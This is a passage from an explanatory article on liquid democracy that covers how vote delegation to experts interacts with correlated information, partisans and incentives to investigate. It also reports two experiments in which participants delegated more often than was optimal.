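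This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the group becomes. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews the research on such limits, including a 1989 result by Philip Boland and colleagues that even one highly influential source can cap the accuracy of a group of any size.

Members may not know whether they share a source. In a three-member example from Mooers and colleagues, the two ordinary members receive the same signal with a known probability and independent signals otherwise. If the expert's accuracy is 0.7 and the signals are always independent, it is better for all three to vote once the ordinary members' accuracy exceeds 0.604. This cut-off rises to 0.625 with a 20% chance of a common signal and to 0.655 with a 50% chance.

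Delegation has an advantage over abstention in this example. When the chance of a common signal is 20% and ordinary members' accuracy is between 0.541 and 0.625, the expert should decide alone. But if members can only vote or abstain, both ordinary members voting is an equilibrium, because one abstention only makes a tie possible. If they can delegate, one delegation is enough to give the expert the decision.

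A possible common signal matters even more on the panel of nine. If all eight ordinary engineers had the same reading, the six who vote under the usual plan would outvote Carla, who has three votes, and be right only 60% of the time. If the probability of a common signal exceeds about 6.5%, the panel does better to let Carla decide alone.

### When the expert shares her source

Carla should receive fewer delegated votes if other members already vote on her evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben stop using their own instruments and read Carla's instead. Their accuracy rises to 80%, but three votes now depend on a single reading. The group is right 81.4% of the time, the same as if Ana and Ben had delegated to Carla. Three independent experts and six ordinary members would be right 86.0% of the time if everybody voted. If Dora and Emil now delegate to Carla, her reading determines five votes and group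 accuracy falls to 80.0%.

A panel can look for shared sources without learning which components were cracked. Two independent engineers with accuracy 0.6 agree on 52% of components on average, or about 26 out of 50, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If they agree on 40, chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The components may just have been easy, so joint mistakes on components of known condition are better evidence. Two independent engineers are both wrong 16% of the time, while two who rely on the same reading are both wrong 40% of the time.

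Groups with the same individual accuracies and the same correlations between pairs of members can have very different majority accuracies, according to work by Serguei Kaniovski that Braha and de Aguiar cite. Their own simulations suggest that it helps to look at who influences whom before the vote, because networks dominated by a few well-connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mainly influenced their neighbours.

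### News that arrives after the votes are delegated

Members can also make the same errors because they all receive the same news. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* analyses what happens when news, such as an audit or a misleading report, arrives after members have delegated but before the delegates vote.

In its simpler example, one member, here called Lena, is always right if the report is accurate and right 40% of the time if it is misleading. The two cases are equally likely, so she is right 70% of the time on average. Everyone else is right 60% of the time in either case. If they all delegate to the person with the highest average, Lena decides alone and is right 70% of the time, while a large group voting directly would almost always be right.

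This loss, however, is ordinary overdelegation. Nobody else's accuracy depends on the report, so on average Lena affects the outcome exactly as a steady expert with accuracy 0.7 would. The report adds the risk that Lena will be right only 40% of the time when it is misleading.

The second example depends on shared errors. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 are steady members, who are right 60% of the time whether the report is accurate or misleading. The other half are volatile members, who are always right after an accurate report and right 30% of the time after a misleading one. The volatile members' average accuracy is 65%.

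- If everybody votes, about 800 votes are correct after an accurate report, but only about 450 after a misleading one. The group is right about half the time.
- If each steady member delegates to a different volatile member, whose average accuracy is higher, the group is again right after accurate reports and wrong after misleading ones.
- If each volatile member delegates to a different steady member, about 60% of the votes are correct after either report, and the group is almost always right.

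The volatile members all do badly at the same time, which is not visible in their average accuracy. The best delegations therefore go to people with lower average accuracy.

Under the proposed remedy, members delegate only to people who are more accurate than they are by a fixed margin, whichever kind of report comes out. A member picks one of these people at random, or votes herself if she knows too few of them. Once the report is out, the remaining errors are independent and every delegation has gone to a better-informed person. Guarantees for independent votes therefore also apply here, provided they still hold when members choose from only some of the better-informed people they know.

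This rule prevents anyone from delegating to Lena, but it also prevents the helpful delegations in the second example, because steady members are less accurate than volatile ones after an accurate report. The group would therefore remain at about 50%. The rule works best where the same people are more accurate in all circumstances.

A looser version also accepts delegates who are much more accurate than the member in one case and slightly less accurate in the other. Suppose a member knows some people who are at least 0.2 more accurate than she is after an accurate report and at most 0.05 less accurate after a misleading one, and others for whom the reverse holds. If she tosses a coin to choose between the two groups, the expected accuracy of her vote rises by at least 0.075 after either report. That still doesn't guarantee better group decisions, because too many votes may go to the same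 person.

A committee would notice the problem only if it recorded members' accuracy separately for different circumstances. It could also let members withdraw their delegations after the news. This helps if they can see the important change, such as the publication of an audit, but not if nobody can tell that the audit is misleading.

### Who still has a reason to investigate

In another three-member example by Mooers and colleagues, the expert has accuracy 0.7, and the other two members, Ana and Ben, can each vote using a free signal with accuracy 0.6 or pay to raise its accuracy to 0.7. A correct decision is worth 1 to each member.

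Suppose Ben votes on his free signal. The committee is right 74.2% of the time if Ana pays for information, 70.0% if she delegates and 69.6% if she votes on her free signal. She will therefore pay up to 0.042 if she can delegate. If she can only vote or abstain, her best free choice is to vote, and she will pay up to 0.046. The option to delegate weakens her reason to investigate because it gives her a better result than voting on her free signal, also without effort.

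That difference is small compared with the loss from free-riding, which occurs with or without delegation. If Ana and Ben both pay to investigate, the committee is right 78.4% of the time. Once one has paid, a second payment adds 0.042 to the expected payoff of each of the three members, or 0.126 in total, but the person paying counts only her own share. At a cost of 0.1, the committee would gain if both investigated, yet neither would do so. If Ben delegates, the expert has a majority, so Ana has no reason to pay.

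On the panel of nine, delegation also gives the expert more reason to investigate and the other engineers less. If Carla, the expert, improves her accuracy from 0.8 to 0.85, group accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points under universal voting and by 3.6 points after two delegations. An ordinary engineer who improves from 0.6 to 0.7 raises group accuracy by 2.1 points under universal voting. After two delegations, she adds only 1.1 points if she is one of the six ordinary engineers who still vote, and nothing if she has delegated.

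Delegation may therefore help when investigation is easiest for the expert, but it is risky when the other members' accuracy depends on their effort. If two engineers delegated and the other six then stopped examining components and guessed, group accuracy would fall from 78.0% without delegation to 73.4%. The panel could detect this by secretly including components of known condition and comparing members' accuracy before and after it allowed delegation.

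### Small committees and rewards for agreement

*Appointed learning for the common good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022) considers a population that hands a decision to a randomly chosen committee. The members are identical, and each can buy as much accuracy as they like. In one example, accuracy 0.5 + x costs 3x³ + 2x², so certainty costs 0.875. A correct decision is again worth 1 to each person. The table applies this cost function to committees of different sizes.

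| Committee members | Accuracy each one buys | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 64.1% |

Here, three equally accurate members do worse than one, because each is less likely to be pivotal and so acquires less accurate information. If accuracies were fixed, the three would do better.

Gersbach and colleagues propose rewards that depend on the margin of the vote, paid for by everyone outside the committee. They do not reward correct decisions, because the truth may emerge too late or never, or individual votes, which should stay secret. In the example, each member of a three-person committee could receive 4.25 if the vote is unanimous. That equals the marginal cost of accuracy at certainty, so no member gains by stopping short of certainty. In the only symmetric equilibrium, all three then investigate fully and the committee is always right.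 In a population of 1,001, this costs each of the other 998 people about 0.013.

The committee needs at least three members, because a single voter always wins by one vote, so such a reward would not affect her choice. Three is also the most efficient size when certainty is attainable, since additional members only duplicate the work. A committee of five with the same reward has a second equilibrium, in which each member is right about 74% of the time and the group about 89%. If no finite effort can achieve certainty, group accuracy approaches 100% only as the committee grows, though the committee can remain a shrinking share of the population.

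The scheme relies on members being anonymous and unable to communicate, as jurors on a blockchain platform might be. It would work badly for nine colleagues, who could collect the reward by agreeing to approve everything. Even without an agreement, they would be more likely to vote unanimously if they all read the same instrument.

### Cancelling partisan votes

Dhillon and colleagues add partisans, who want one option regardless of the evidence. A partisan does best by voting for her side and never delegates. One of their examples has nine members: three partisans of one option, one partisan of the other, an expert and four less informed members.

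Suppose three of the four partisans want every component approved because they have shares in the supplier, and the fourth wants every component rejected. Carla is the expert, with accuracy 0.8, and the other four members have broken instruments. If those four vote on their readings anyway, the panel approves 89% of sound components but rejects only 26% of cracked ones, and is right 57.5% of the time.

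Two of the four could vote to reject every component. Each side would then have three fixed votes, and if the other two abstained, Carla would decide and the panel would be right 80.0% of the time. The two voting to reject would behave just like partisans, although they only want the correct decision.

This plan needs coordination, because if all four voted to reject, they and the fourth partisan would form a majority and the panel would reject everything. Delegation is simpler because nobody has to be assigned a different role. If all four delegate to Carla, she holds five votes and decides alone.

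Cancelling partisan votes does not reduce the group's accuracy when the members who do it have no evidence of their own. But if the four each had accuracy 0.6, and two cancelled the partisans' lead while the other two voted on their readings, group accuracy would be 74.4%, compared with 80.0% if they delegated to Carla. Neither method works if one side's partisans outnumber the other's by more than the number of members who want the correct decision, because the partisans then decide every vote.

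### Delegating to someone of unknown loyalty

In a variant of the original panel, Carla may secretly be a partisan who wants every component approved. Half of the components are sound, so a partisan's vote is correct half the time. If two engineers delegate to her, group accuracy rises from 78.0% to 81.4% if she is loyal, but falls from 71.0% to 59.6% if she is a partisan. If at least four delegate to a partisan, the panel approves everything and is right half the time.

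Members can allow for the chance that she is a partisan by lowering their estimate of her accuracy. If that chance is 10%, her expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. This is just below the accuracy at which a second colleague should delegate, so only one should. If the chance exceeds about 36%, nobody should delegate.

A partisan's votes may reveal her. A loyal Carla approves about half of all components, so the probability that she approves five in a row is about 1 in 32. If members initially saw a 10% chance that she was a partisan, five approvals in a row should raise their estimate to 78%. They can make this check only if they can see how their delegate votes, and a careful partisan could evade it by voting honestly on components she doesn't care about. Members can also examine her errors on components whose condition is known, since a loyal member errs in both directions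 and a partisan in only one.

When members know the expert's aims, they can choose to delegate only if they share those aims. Mooers and colleagues give an example with an expert of accuracy 0.8 and two other members of accuracy 0.6. Each of the two is equally likely to want what the expert wants or the opposite. In the best equilibrium with delegation, those who share the expert's aim delegate and those who oppose it vote, and an ordinary member gets the result she wants 56.4% of the time.

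The figure is the same if the expert's allies abstain instead. The two methods differ only when one colleague is an ally and the other an opponent. The ally then gets her way 80% of the time if she delegates and 60% if she abstains, while the opponent gets her way 20% and 40% of the time. A member is equally likely to be the ally or the opponent, so the gain and the loss cancel out. Conflicting aims alone are therefore not a reason to prefer delegation to abstention.

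### What theory guarantees when aims are hidden

Dhillon and colleagues show that the best equilibrium with delegation is still at least as good as the best one without it when members' aims are private. They consider a version of the game in which partisans share everybody else's payoff but can vote only for their own side. The partisans behave as before, but all payoffs are now common, so the earlier argument for common-interest games applies.

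The guarantee holds for any group size and any distribution of members' private aims and accuracies. But "at least as good" can mean no better, as when loyalties are so doubtful that nobody should delegate. The proof also does not show that members will find the best equilibrium. To do so, they would have to judge how likely each colleague is to be a partisan and then coordinate on one plan.

The worst equilibrium with delegation can be worse than the best one without it. With a 10% chance that Carla is a partisan, the panel is right 77.3% of the time if everybody votes and 79.2% if one engineer delegates to her. If all eight delegate, which is still an equilibrium, it is right 77.0% of the time.

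## Two experiments on how people delegate and how well their groups decide

Delegation can help or hurt a committee, depending on which equilibrium its members reach. Theory does not predict which one they will reach, so Mooers and colleagues ran two experiments. In both, participants earned more money when their group was right, and a delegated vote always went to an expert. In one experiment, participants knew their own accuracy and the experts' accuracy as exact percentages. In the other, they judged the direction of moving dots and could only guess how accurate anyone was.

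### Finding the prize

In the experiment with exact percentages, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box with equal probability. Each participant received a private message naming one of the colours, along with the probability that the message was correct. For experts, this probability was always 70%. For everyone else, it was equally likely to be any whole percentage from 50 to 70. Groups had either five members, including one expert, or fifteen members, including three experts.

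Ordinary members could vote or delegate to an expert under one rule, and vote or abstain under the other. Experts had to vote. If there were three experts, the computer picked at random which one received a delegated vote. After each round, everyone learned where the prize was, how many votes each box had received, how the experts had voted, and how many members had delegated or abstained. The computer then chose new experts at random for the next round.

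The participants were 300 students, split equally between two designs. In Design 1, which Mooers and colleagues ran over Zoom in the summer of 2021, each student played 20 rounds under one combination of rule and group size and 20 under another. A session lasted about 90 minutes and paid $26 on average. In Design 2, each student played 40 rounds under a single combination. Students in Design 2 also stated which box they favoured when they delegated or abstained, so Mooers and colleagues could see what universal voting would have decided. For Design 1, they had to simulate the missing votes. Under each rule, each design produced 240 decisions by groups of five and 120 by groups of fifteen.

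### Too many people delegated

In the best equilibrium, members of a group of five delegate if their message is at most 54% accurate, and members of a group of fifteen delegate if it is at most 53% accurate. Accuracy levels this low make up 24% and 19% of the possible levels. The predicted rate of abstention is higher, at about 40% for both group sizes. The observed rates in the table are approximate averages calculated from Mooers and colleagues' regressions.

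| Choice and group size | Best equilibrium | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation, groups of 5 | 24% | 53% | 79% |
| Delegation, groups of 15 | 19% | 57% | 68% |
| Abstention, groups of 5 | about 40% | 35% | 43% |
| Abstention, groups of 15 | about 40% | 42% | 50% |

Students therefore abstained at about the best rate, but delegated at roughly two to three and a half times the best rate. In a group of five, the expert controls the decision once two of the four ordinary members delegate. If members delegated independently at the best rate, the expert would control about a quarter of decisions. At the observed rates, the expert would control 73% of decisions in Design 1 and 97% in Design 2.

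The students' choices were systematic. In Design 1, about 60% of students behaved exactly as if they had a personal cut-off, delegating or abstaining whenever their accuracy was below it and voting whenever it was above. About 40% did so in Design 2, which had twice as many rounds and so more chances to deviate. But their cut-offs for delegation were too high, averaging 60.4% in groups of five and 61.4% in groups of fifteen in Design 1.

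Participants also delegated more than was sensible given what the others were doing. Suppose three of the four ordinary members in a group of five delegate whenever their accuracy is below 60.4%. The fourth should then never delegate, even if her own message is no better than a coin toss. Her choice matters mostly when one of the three has delegated and the other two have voted against the expert. Those two kept their votes because their messages were fairly accurate, and when they agree against the expert they are right about 60% of the time, so even a random vote is better than another vote for the expert.

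Some people delegated although they were almost as accurate as the expert. Among students with an accuracy of 65% or more, 37% delegated in groups of five and 27% in groups of fifteen, averaged over the two designs. The corresponding rates of abstention were only 9% and 13%. The delegation rate in groups of five differed greatly between the designs, at about 15% in Design 1 and 60% in Design 2. Only 30 students in Design 2 played with delegation in groups of five, so part of the difference may come from who happened to take part.

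### Comparing the groups' decisions

Delegation led to less accurate decisions than universal voting in three of the four combinations of design and group size. Abstention did as well as universal voting or slightly better in all four. But none of these differences was statistically significant.

The main reason is that the rules usually give the same result. Universal voting would have produced the same decision in more than 70% of cases under delegation and more than 84% under abstention. If delegation and universal voting disagree on 60 of 240 decisions, only those 60 help show which rule is better. Even if the two were equally good, one could easily be right on 34 of the 60 by luck. The possible benefit was also tiny, since the best equilibrium improves on universal voting by 1.4 percentage points in groups of five, or about three extra correct decisions in 240.

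Mooers and colleagues therefore used resampling, also called bootstrapping, which builds many simulated repetitions of an experiment from the choices people made in the real one.

1. Draw 15 students at random from those who played under a given rule and group size, keeping all of each student's choices together. The same student can be drawn more than once.
2. From these students' choices, pick three that they made as experts and twelve that they made as ordinary members. Form one group of fifteen or three groups of five, and work out the decision under the rule and under universal voting.
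3. Repeat the second step to simulate a full session, then draw another 15 students, until there are as many decisions as in the real experiment. This completes one replication.
4. Take only the decisions on which the two rules disagree, and see which rule was right more often.

They ran 100,000 replications for each rule and group size in each design. The next table averages results across the two designs. The last column gives the most common gap between the share of disagreements the rule got right and the share universal voting got right.

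| Rule | Group size | Replications in which universal voting did better | Most common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 5 | 70% | 8 points worse |
| Delegation | 15 | 67% | 5 points worse |
| Abstention | 5 | 44% | 5 points better |
| Abstention | 15 | 31% | 14 points better |

When universal voting and delegation led to different decisions in groups of five, the most likely outcome was that universal voting was right 54% of the time and delegation 46%. The 70% is a different figure, although the paper's introduction describes it roughly as the share of disagreements in which universal voting was right. In groups of five, the two methods disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so delegation lowered group accuracy by about two percentage points. In groups of fifteen the loss was about one point. By the same calculation, abstention raised accuracy by about one point in groups of five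 and two in groups of fifteen, close to the best that theory allows.

This is fairly weak evidence about group accuracy. Two equally good rules would each come out ahead in about half of the replications, and 70% is not far enough from half to rule out luck. Running more resampled replications would not help, because they all reuse the choices of the same few dozen students.

Chance variation in the accuracy of students' messages also affected the results. In groups of five, universal voting beat delegation in 85% of replications based on Design 1 but in only 55% of those based on Design 2, although students delegated much more in Design 2. In Design 1, the messages that experts in these groups received happened to be right 66.7% of the time instead of the intended 70%, while the other members' were right 62.2% of the time instead of 60%. With those accuracies, universal voting would beat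 an expert deciding alone by nearly seven points, instead of the intended 1.7. The results that Campbell and colleagues presented in 2022 came from Design 1 alone, so they made delegation in small groups look worse than the newer results do.

The evidence about behaviour is much stronger because it comes from thousands of individual choices. In Design 1, if the cut-offs for delegation and abstention were really the same, the probability of seeing such a large difference between them would be 3% for groups of five and 0.5% for groups of fifteen.

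### Judging moving dots

The exact percentages could have caused some of the overdelegation. A student who sees 55% for herself and 70% for the expert naturally compares the two and may not think about anyone else. About 10% of votes went against the voter's own message, mostly when its accuracy was low, perhaps because the percentages led some students to think they should vote against a 55% message almost half the time. No message was worse than a coin toss, which may have favoured universal voting.

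To address these concerns, Mooers and colleagues designed a second experiment that gave participants no percentages for the decision at hand. They recruited 550 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw 300 dots on a screen for one second. In the easier version, 5% of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and the participant had to say which way the 5% moved.

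After a training phase, each participant made 120 of these judgements. Groups had 5, 15 or 125 members, and the largest groups had a harder version in which only 3% of the dots moved together. The experts were the fifth of the group who had scored best on the previous 40 judgements, and they had to vote. After each judgement, the other members chose between voting and delegating in half of the groups, and between voting and abstaining in the other half. Everybody stated a direction before this choice, so Mooers and colleagues knew what each group would have decided if everyone had voted.

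Participants were right 59% of the time in the easier version and 56% in the harder one. In the easier version, 9% of participants did worse than guessing, getting fewer than half of their 120 judgements right. If everybody's true accuracy had been 59%, only about 2% would have scored that low by chance.

People still delegated about half the time when they did not have exact percentages. Delegation was more than twice as common as abstention in groups of five and 60% more common in groups of fifteen. Mooers and colleagues do not call this overdelegation, because the best rate depends on what participants believed about each other's accuracy, and they did not measure those beliefs during the task.

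The resampled results favour universal voting over delegation more clearly than in the experiment with boxes.

| Group size | Replications in which universal voting beat delegation | Replications in which universal voting beat abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 58% |
| 15 | 97% | 69% |
| 125 | 95% | 48% |

The result is clearer because each replication now contained 1,440 decisions by groups of five instead of 240, which reduced the effect of luck, and not because delegation did more damage. In groups of five, the most common split of the disagreements was again 54% to 46%, which lowers group accuracy by about two percentage points. The figure for groups of 125 is less reliable than it looks, because only one group of that size used delegation and, according to Campbell and colleagues, it disagreed with universal voting on about 12% of its decisions, or roughly 14 out of 120.

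The theory of voting with known accuracies explains why delegation did badly here. In the easier version, experts were right 63% of the time and ordinary members 58%, so an expert's judgement deserved only about 1.65 times the weight of an ordinary member's. In a group of five whose ordinary members are all equally accurate, nobody should delegate to such an expert.

Participants' actual accuracy hardly predicted whether they delegated, so the groups discarded good judgements about as readily as bad ones. Delegation could still have helped if the least accurate members had been the ones to delegate. At these average accuracies, a group of five should be right 66.5% of the time if everyone votes, and 63.9% of the time if ordinary members delegate half the time regardless of their accuracy. This difference of 2.6 percentage points is close to the loss in the experiment.

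### Overrating the experts

At the end of the experiment with dots, Mooers and colleagues asked participants how often they thought they had been right, and how often the experts had been. On average, participants estimated their own accuracy well but overestimated the experts'. In the easier version, they put their own accuracy at 58%, when it was 59%, and the experts' at 71%, when it was 63%. In the harder version, they put the experts' accuracy at 70%, when it was 59%.

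Participants probably did not allow for the luck in the experts' earlier scores, which is an easy mistake to make when a test is short. Their estimates would have been about right for the people who did best in the current round, but nobody can know who those people will be when delegating.

These mistaken beliefs would justify some delegation. If experts were right 71% of the time and other members 58%, an expert's judgement would be worth about 2.8 ordinary ones, and one of the four ordinary members in a group of five should delegate. In fact about two did, so overrating the experts explains only part of the delegation.

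Beliefs predicted behaviour much better than actual accuracy did. In Campbell and colleagues' analysis, participants who thought the experts' lead over them was ten percentage points larger delegated or abstained about six points more often. But participants with the same beliefs still delegated 23 to 25 points more often than they abstained. So beliefs about accuracy can help explain who chooses not to vote directly, but not why so many more people do so when it means delegating rather than abstaining.

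These measurements are rough. Participants gave each estimate only once, after the task was over, and earned just 25 cents if it was within five percentage points of the truth.

### Why people delegate more than they abstain

Stigma against abstaining cannot by itself explain why people delegated more than was good for the group. People may dislike abstaining because it looks like a refusal to take a position, while delegating to an expert seems responsible. But if this were the main reason they delegated too much, they would also have abstained too little. They abstained about as often as they should have in the experiment with boxes, and too often in Morton and Tyran's earlier experiment. Stigma might still play a part if people defer to experts too readily under any rule and stigma happens to bring abstention back down to about the right level. Neither experiment tests this possibility.

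Distrust of the other ordinary members would explain both parts of the pattern. Someone who thinks too many badly informed people are voting will want to give the experts more votes. She will also be reluctant to abstain, because that would leave the decision to the people she distrusts. Mooers and colleagues checked that this reasoning is correct for the groups in their experiment.

But students in the experiment with boxes learned after every round how many others had delegated. Anyone who worried that too few were delegating should have noticed that many were and delegated less. Mooers and colleagues found almost no sign of this. In Design 2, for example, when one more of the others in a group of five delegated, a student's own probability of delegating then fell by only 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is evidence against distrust, but it isn't decisive,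 because the students learned how many others had voted but not how accurate those voters were. Participants in the experiment with dots received no such feedback, so their distrust could have lasted throughout.

Mooers and colleagues favour two other explanations, both involving a mistake in reasoning. People may overlook the signals that delegation discards and judge an arrangement only by how accurate the remaining voters are. This mistake does less harm under abstention, because each voter has only one vote, so no expert can accumulate a majority.

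Neither experiment tests this explanation directly, but Mooers and colleagues suggest an experiment that would. A single person would divide votes among computerised experts whose accuracies she knows. In another task, she would decide which of the same experts should vote and which should abstain. If she gave nearly all the votes to the most accurate experts in the first task but let many of them vote in the second, her mistake could not come from wrong guesses about how other people behave, since no other people would be involved.

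People may also think only about themselves and the expert. If the group were just the voter and the expert, delegating would be right for any voter less accurate than the expert, even by one percentage point. But abstaining naturally makes people think about who will vote instead. The best evidence for this explanation is that students with accuracies of 65% or more delegated much more often than they abstained.

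However, most of those students voted, and the share who delegated fell steadily as accuracy rose. Many people must therefore have considered more than whether the expert was better than they were. Some may have thought about the other members but assumed they would all vote. If the others all vote, the best cut-off in a group of five is 60.9%, close to the average of 60.4% in Design 1. This may be a coincidence, since individual cut-offs varied widely and the delegation rate in Design 2 corresponds to a cut-off of about 66%.

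In the experiment with dots, people delegated much more than they abstained even when they saw no percentages for themselves and the experts, so the percentages are unlikely to be the main cause. People could still have used their own impressions to compare themselves with the experts.

### How other committees might differ

The harm from overdelegation depends heavily on how much more accurate the expert is than the other voters. Suppose each of the eight ordinary engineers on the panel of nine delegated to Carla with probability 53%, the rate in Design 1's groups of five. If her accuracy were 0.7, like that of the experts in the experiment with boxes, the panel would be right 70.8% of the time, compared with 75.7% under universal voting. If it were 0.8, the panel would be right 80.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% under universal voting, even though the engineers would still be delegating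 too much.

Mooers and colleagues gave their experts a smaller advantage. They wanted to compare delegation with abstention, so they chose accuracies for which both could improve slightly on universal voting. As a result, even perfect play would probably not have produced a visible benefit from delegation.

Members of a real committee may also behave differently from students and online workers who make many quick decisions for small payments. Committee members can usually talk before they vote, but participants in the experiments could not communicate. Discussion can help or harm a group, and the experiments do not show which it would have done here.

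Participants also could not choose which expert received their vote. Members of a real committee could spread their votes more evenly than random assignment does, or they could all choose the same well-known person. When Berinsky and colleagues let groups of acquaintances choose their own delegates, people delegated 46% of the time, nearly as often as in the experiment with dots. In the 18 DAOs that a16z crypto describes, members delegated only about 17% of the voting power, but low participation there may have many causes besides caution about delegating.

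Perhaps the most important difference is that participants had to work out for themselves how many people should delegate, which is hard to learn from experience. An unnecessary delegation usually doesn't change the decision. When it does, the expert is often right, so the delegator sees a good result almost as often as a bad one. In Design 1, students still delegated too much in their last ten rounds.

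A committee could tell its members in advance when to delegate. In a group of five like those in the experiment with boxes, members would be told to delegate only if their accuracy is 54% or lower. Mooers and colleagues tested neither this instruction nor a limit on the number of votes an expert can receive, so their results do not show whether people would still delegate too much with either kind of help.
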